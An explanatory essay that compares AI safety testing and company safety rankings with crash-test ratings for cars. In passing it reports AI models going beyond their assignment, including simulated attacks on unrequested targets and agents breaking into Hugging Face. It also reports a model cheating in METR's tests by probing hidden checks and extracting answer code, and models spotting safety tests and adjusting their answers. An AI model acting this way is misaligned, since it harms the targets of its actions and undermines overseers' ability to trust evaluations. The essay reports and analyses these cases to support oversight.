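Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested advanced models since November 2023. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in its first year, describes the method. AISI staff check whether a model can help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, whether it can act without human oversight, and whether it can manipulate people's beliefs. They also try to break the safeguards that should make it refuse dangerous requests. They begin with automated tests, which take a week or two including checks. If the results are worrying, experts probe the model by hand for up to several weeks. They may also run a trial that compares people who use the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as an internet search.

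AISI recently tested GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), AISI used a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In a simulation, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

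OpenAI's own test of whether a model goes beyond its assignment gave the opposite result from AISI's. On Astra's launch page, OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. The two tests used different tasks and settings, so both results may be accurate. But a customer who read only the launch page would conclude that the newer model was better behaved, and AISI's result is a good reason to doubt that.

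METR, an American non-profit, measures the length of tasks a model can complete by itself. Its main figure, the 50 percent time horizon, is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. When METR (2026) tested Sol that June, OpenAI supplied the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw reasoning, the working notes it writes before it answers.

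### Grading a company

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best-known ranking of AI companies, the *AI Safety Index*. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.

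FLI's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, and seven academics and policy specialists graded it. Each of them graded the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. FLI averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the six areas, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0. The last column below comes from a different rating, by the French non-profit SaferAI.

| Company | FLI score, summer 2026 | FLI grade | FLI grade, winter 2025 | Answered FLI's 2026 survey | SaferAI score, 2025 |
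|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes | 21% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | Yes | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | No | – |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No | – |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | – | No | – |

The five companies that answered FLI's survey took the top five places. Answering it is one of the 37 indicators, and the answers also gave the graders evidence they could not find elsewhere, such as how companies treat whistleblowers. xAI did not reply this time and fell from fourth to seventh. A secretive company may well be careless too, so the pattern does not prove that failing to answer lowered any company's grade. A crash-test laboratory hardly depends on a carmaker's cooperation, because it can test a car whose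 maker refuses to talk.

Mistral, a French company that FLI graded for the first time, came last. It told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, while the three top-ranked companies mainly develop closed ones. But the three Chinese companies in the index also release open models, and all ranked above Mistral. Mistral also did not answer the survey, which weakens its complaint.

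SaferAI assesses only safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will detect and limit catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked it. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best provision from any of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 51 percent.

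G42's framework, which SaferAI had helped the company write, came third at 24 percent. SaferAI discloses this and publishes its reasoning for all 780 scores, so anyone can check them. FLI keeps its seven graders' individual marks confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the graders agreed.

The raters disagree about some companies. SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and her colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains firmer commitments, while the other rankings also count research and other publications. NHTSA and IIHS differ in a somewhat similar way, since they crash the same car differently, but researchers can check which crash test better predicts deaths, which they can't do for the AI rankings.

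FLI and SaferAI also rely heavily on what companies publish. FLI says it has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. SaferAI gives credit for a written commitment whether or not the company keeps it. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, yet it released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on the model's abilities and risks. Its draft framework also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the cyber limits, and a month after releasing the model, xAI published a final version of the framework without the limits.

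### Have companies changed their conduct?

Meta is the most promising example of rankings putting pressure on a developer. It failed FLI's first index in 2024, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Meta later published a safety framework, and by 2026 it had risen to a D+ and fourth place.

However, Meta and other companies had promised at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a framework, before FLI had graded anyone. Companies can also use such a framework to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. FLI itself notes that five companies, including Meta, published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. As with side airbags in 2003, a ranking, a voluntary commitment and an expected law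 all pressed companies to make the same change at about the same time.

But the leading companies have retreated from one important promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to pause development if a model was about to reach a dangerous level and adequate protections were not ready. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to FLI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, some by making them depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from FLI's report that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

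FLI's graders criticised the retreat, and FLI told Anthropic to reverse it. But Anthropic's overall grade was C+ before and after the change, and it stayed in first place. Its framework was still more detailed than most, and the new version included commitments on outside review, which may have made up for the lost pledge. Anthropic (2026) attributed the rewrite to what it had learned in more than two years of using the policy. A ranking with real power over companies should have made such a change damaging to the company, and there is little sign that it did.

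AISI says developers can improve their safeguards once it shows them which attacks work. This may be the most direct benefit of outside testing, but developers and testers usually deal with each other in private. When a developer explains publicly why it changed something, the reason may have nothing to do with a grade. OpenAI, for example, says it designed its new test of whether models go beyond their assignment in response to a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

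The restrictions on Anthropic's releases in 2026 also had other causes. In April it gave its Mythos model only to a few trusted organisations because the model could find software flaws useful to attackers. In June, when Anthropic had the best grade in the industry, the US Commerce Department cited national security and ordered it to suspend Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, within days of the model's public release.

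Stelling and her colleagues say that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or their relations with regulators. This is plausible, since researchers who can choose their employer may care about safety more than most car buyers do. But the claim is general and draws on other people's research, and they give no estimate comparable to the 11 percent increase in sales that Duong and Scott attribute to an IIHS award.

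Such an estimate would be hard to make because the raters cover nearly all the leading developers, leaving few similar companies for comparison. Researchers could instead use changes in the criteria, as Duong and Scott did. In 2026, FLI added indicators for military use and for the response to serious incidents. If companies now improve faster in those two areas than in comparable areas that no ranking covers, it would be fairly good evidence that the grades matter.

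### Access to the model

IIHS can buy a car from a dealer and test it however it likes. Anyone can pay to use a released AI model and test how it answers questions. But the most informative tests need things developers do not sell, such as the model before its release, a version without safeguards, or the model's raw reasoning.

Developers can attach conditions to that access. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post about Sol because OpenAI had shared sensitive information with METR. METR still reported that Sol cheated in its tests more often than any public model it had tested in the same way, so OpenAI evidently did not insist on a flattering report. But readers cannot know whether OpenAI asked METR to remove anything. NHTSA, by contrast, promised to publish any valid retest, good or bad, even when the carmaker had paid for it.

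Henshall (2024) reported in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* that companies did not have to give METR access to their systems, and that evaluators who criticised a company risked losing access. Beth Barnes, METR's founder and a former OpenAI researcher, wanted governments to make access compulsory. METR's policy director said that its work was closer to a research collaboration than to outside oversight. METR required its staff to sell any financial interest in companies that developed the kinds of systems it tested.

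Voluntary access also lets developers choose easier tests. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) warns that competition could discourage developers from accepting strong evaluations. Suppose one tester would probably find a dangerous ability in a model and another would probably miss it. A developer in a hurry would prefer the lenient one, and a rival that chose the strict one might have to delay its product. Carmakers in 1979 could not avoid NHTSA's 35 mph wall test by choosing a more lenient tester.

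### One model, several scores

Even when a developer cooperates and the tester is skilled, the results can depend on how they run the test. For example, in METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes submitted unfinished work to find out what hidden checks it would face, and once it extracted hidden source code with information about the expected answer, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

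Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. Without cheating, it succeeds twice and fails three times. In the other five attempts, it reaches the right answer by cheating. Its success rate is 20 percent if the tester counts cheating as failure, 70 percent if the tester counts it as success, and 40 percent if the tester excludes those runs. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50 percent, so how the tester counts cheating can change it a lot.

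METR normally counts cheating as failure, and on that basis Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts this about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Counting cheating as success raised Sol's figure to over 270 hours, and METR's middle estimate was 71 hours. METR did not believe that Sol was far ahead of other leading models, so it did not treat the highest figure as accurate.

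The second example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules by playing. The score depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and determines what the model can remember between moves. After Sol did badly in the official harness, OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) to argue that different settings gave a much better result. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the newer model.

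| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Astra's score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that the model chooses to carry forward | 62.7% | About $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its internal reasoning, with long histories compressed | 99.9% | About $19,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the second harness, even with OpenAI's reasoning-effort setting at zero. That was 34 points above the model's best result in the standard harness, so the software around the model affected its score more than the reasoning setting did.

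OpenAI advertised Astra's 99.9 percent score on its launch page. Many news reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared it with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored about eight times as much as Sol when both used the standard harness, but comparing scores from different harnesses makes it look like nearly thirteen times.

Customers may well use a model with OpenAI's preferred settings, so the higher score is not false. When carmakers sold side airbags as an option, IIHS faced a similar problem and published separate grades for cars with and without them. ARC Prize did much the same. But Toyota Camry buyers could see side airbags on the price list, while few readers of a headline about AI would know what a harness is or which one produced the score.

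METR's time horizon and the ARC-AGI-3 score measure what a model can do, not how safe it is. A high score may even be a warning, because a model that can work alone for longer can also do more damage. Competing for the best score on such tests pushes a company to make its model more capable, whereas a carmaker competing for five stars has to protect people better.

### From a score to a real injury

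Some researchers compare AI tests to crash tests and conclude that the comparison fails. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that engineers understand which physical factors decide the outcome of a crash, so if a car withstands an impact at 100 km/h, they can expect it to withstand a slower one. Nobody has a similar theory of AI models. A model may therefore do well on a test and still behave dangerously in everyday use, and the test gives no reliable estimate of how likely this is.

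This is right about AI but overrates crash tests. Belts that suit a severe crash may be too stiff for a mild one, and two vehicles with good side-impact grades from IIHS protected the driver's head very badly in NHTSA's pole test. Crash ratings are credible less because of the theory behind them than because of records of real crashes, which Kahane in America and Lie and Tingvall in Sweden used to check whether people survived more often in better-rated cars.

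AI raters have hardly any real-world records of the gravest harms. If no one has yet used a model to make a biological weapon, researchers can't count how often well-rated models prevented it. They have to use substitutes, such as testing whether a model helps volunteers with a harmless laboratory task that resembles a dangerous one. AISI says that evaluators must check carefully whether these substitutes are appropriate, and that the science is too young to certify a model as safe.

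Crash ratings also began without this kind of proof. NHTSA had been publishing results for about 15 years before Kahane's study appeared. The lack of validation is so far a reason to treat AI scores cautiously, but not to stop testing. Researchers could check scores against frequent harms much sooner. If companies reported privacy leaks, successful fraud and damage by AI agents in a common format, along with how much people used each model, researchers could compare the incidents with earlier test results.

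Even FLI's grade for current harms depends heavily on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). One of its graders called this part of the index "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". FLI agrees that benchmarks miss many harms, including self-harm and wrongful deaths linked to chatbots, and this is partly why it added its indicator for serious incidents.

Unlike cars, AI models can also react to being tested. OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a late-2026 item in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* news feed, which cites The Decoder. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a better score could mean that it has become better at spotting tests. According to the same item, AISI warned British policymakers that the monitoring of AI models was falling behind the models.

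### Tests that age in months

IIHS's first side test took about a decade to lose most of its ability to distinguish between new cars. AI tests become outdated much faster. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8 percent with Sol to 62.7 percent with Astra in a single summer. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's set would take a person 16 hours or more. METR's figures for the strongest models therefore depend on a handful of tasks.

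A developer can also change a model after a test by connecting it to the internet, letting customers retrain it for special purposes or updating it. AISI suggests testing again after such changes, and also when outsiders find new ways to get better results from an existing model. A car's structure stays the same after it is rated, although software updates are starting to change cars somewhat.

Grades of companies take even longer to publish. FLI chose the companies for its 2026 index from a leaderboard of 11 April, stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and published in July. By then DeepSeek had released another model, and the American government had blocked and then unblocked one of Anthropic's. Company grades stay useful for longer than test scores because policies and governance change less often than models do, but they are little help in judging a company's newest release.

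Ratings could in principle work better on AI developers than on carmakers because AI developers can respond faster. A carmaker may need five years to redesign a car after a bad grade, while an AI developer can publish a missing policy in weeks and change a safeguard between releases. AI developers therefore can't use long redesign times to justify delay, as carmakers can.

### Who would reward a safer company?

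Some kinds of AI safety protect the buyer, as a strong car body protects the people inside. A business wants a model that keeps its data private and does not delete its files, and it may pay more for one. But if a model helps a stranger attack a hospital's computers, the harm falls on the hospital and its patients. Customers have little selfish reason to pay for protection against that, just as few car buyers paid for softer bonnets to protect pedestrians.

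Euro NCAP partly solved the problem of overall ratings hiding weak areas by refusing five stars to cars that did badly on pedestrian protection. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) instead averages its grades in six areas and sets no minimum for any of them. Anthropic's overall C+ therefore hides the difference between its B+ for information sharing and its D+ for existential safety. A rule like Euro NCAP's would tie a company's overall grade to its weakest area. For all nine companies in FLI's index, existential safety is the weakest area or tied for weakest.

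Large customers could put pressure on AI developers by refusing to buy below a certain grade, as the Swedish Road Administration did with cars. A government that required at least a C from FLI could choose among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but no company would qualify if it required a B. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades describe companies and do not certify how safely a particular model works in practice. A hospital would need a test of the specific product to know whether it is safe for its patients.

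Powerful buyers may also want less caution. By FLI's account, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic lost the contract after refusing over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A customer that large can make safety costly for a developer, whereas fleet rules in Sweden had the opposite effect.

Insurers paid for IIHS because safer cars reduced the claims they had to pay. They would have a similar motive to test AI if they had to pay for the damage it does. Families have sued OpenAI, Google and others over suicides in which they say chatbots played a part, and such suits give liability insurers a reason to learn which companies are careful. But insurers use past claims to price a risk, and there are few for AI. They also have little reason to care about losses so large that no policy would cover them. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center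 for AI Safety, told Henshall that the focus on testing distracted from laws that would make AI companies liable for harm. Such laws would give insurers more reason to pay for testing.

### Are the rankings worth having?

The best argument for rankings is that they show what is possible. When one company publishes clear limits or hires outside auditors, its competitors can no longer convincingly claim that it can't be done. In SaferAI's ratings, the median company could nearly triple its score, to 51 percent, by copying provisions that others have already written. Euro NCAP's ratings similarly showed what carmakers could achieve when the Volvo S40 earned a fourth star that had been called impossible.

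Regular grading also reveals when companies weaken their safety commitments. Companies can rewrite a long policy without announcing what they removed, and few outsiders will compare the two versions. FLI and SaferAI both compare them, and FLI's findings about the weakened pause promises reached the news. Lawmakers can write rules to address the gaps that raters find, much as the tests behind crash ratings later appeared in safety standards. Barnes argued more modestly in 2024 that a flawed safety plan that critics can improve is better than none.

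Opponents worry that weak tests will make dangerous work look respectable. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, told Henshall that METR and others risked "safetywashing", because companies would exaggerate very early scientific results to justify continuing. A similar danger arises when a carmaker advertises five stars in a saturated rating. The danger is greater for AI, because crash-test stars at least measured something related to injuries.

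Rankings can also reward the wrong work. A company that wants a better grade from SaferAI can write a better document, which takes far less work than making a model safer. SaferAI admits that public assessment may encourage companies to make promises mainly for their reputation. Carmakers did something similar when they strengthened only the side of the car that IIHS tested, but that change still protected the driver, while an unkept promise protects no one.

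FLI's own views also affect its grades. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company that thinks this policy is mistaken loses credit for its opinion. FLI is open about this, but IIHS does not rate cars on their makers' policy views.

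The objections are strongest against treating a grade as proof of safety, and FLI and SaferAI do not claim that their grades prove it. No company now scores high enough for its overall grade to be much of an advertisement, so the risk of false reassurance is small. That risk would grow if grades rose while the raters still could not check what companies actually do.

### Pledges, auditors and laws

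Auditors inside a company could check claims that outside graders have to take on trust. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for outside reviewers of the company's risk reports, with separate sections on how to select them and what access they get. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to embedded evaluators, outside testers who would work within it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported.

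Embedded evaluators would see models before release and could watch how staff use them, which a rater with a purchased subscription can't do. But a developer that voluntarily promises this access can also limit or withdraw it, as several did with their promises to pause. Embedded evaluators would be more useful if someone other than the developer chose them and if they could publish unfavorable findings without the developer's permission.

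On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Like the carmakers' commitments on side airbags and automatic braking, the accord has no legal force. But it lacks their measurable targets, such as a maximum head injury score, so outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a company has kept its word.

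State laws give some of these promises more legal force. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although Stelling and her colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. FLI also lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws in force or due to take effect. California's AB 1405 is a bill about auditors. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the public needs some assurance that they are independent and competent.

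A law that holds companies to their own promises can discourage the firm promises that a ranking rewards. SaferAI gives a company more credit for writing that it "will" pause than that it "may consider" pausing. Under SB 53, a company that writes "will" and then doesn't pause could face a fine, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer "may". Carmakers never had this choice with safety standards, because NHTSA wrote them and applied them to every car.
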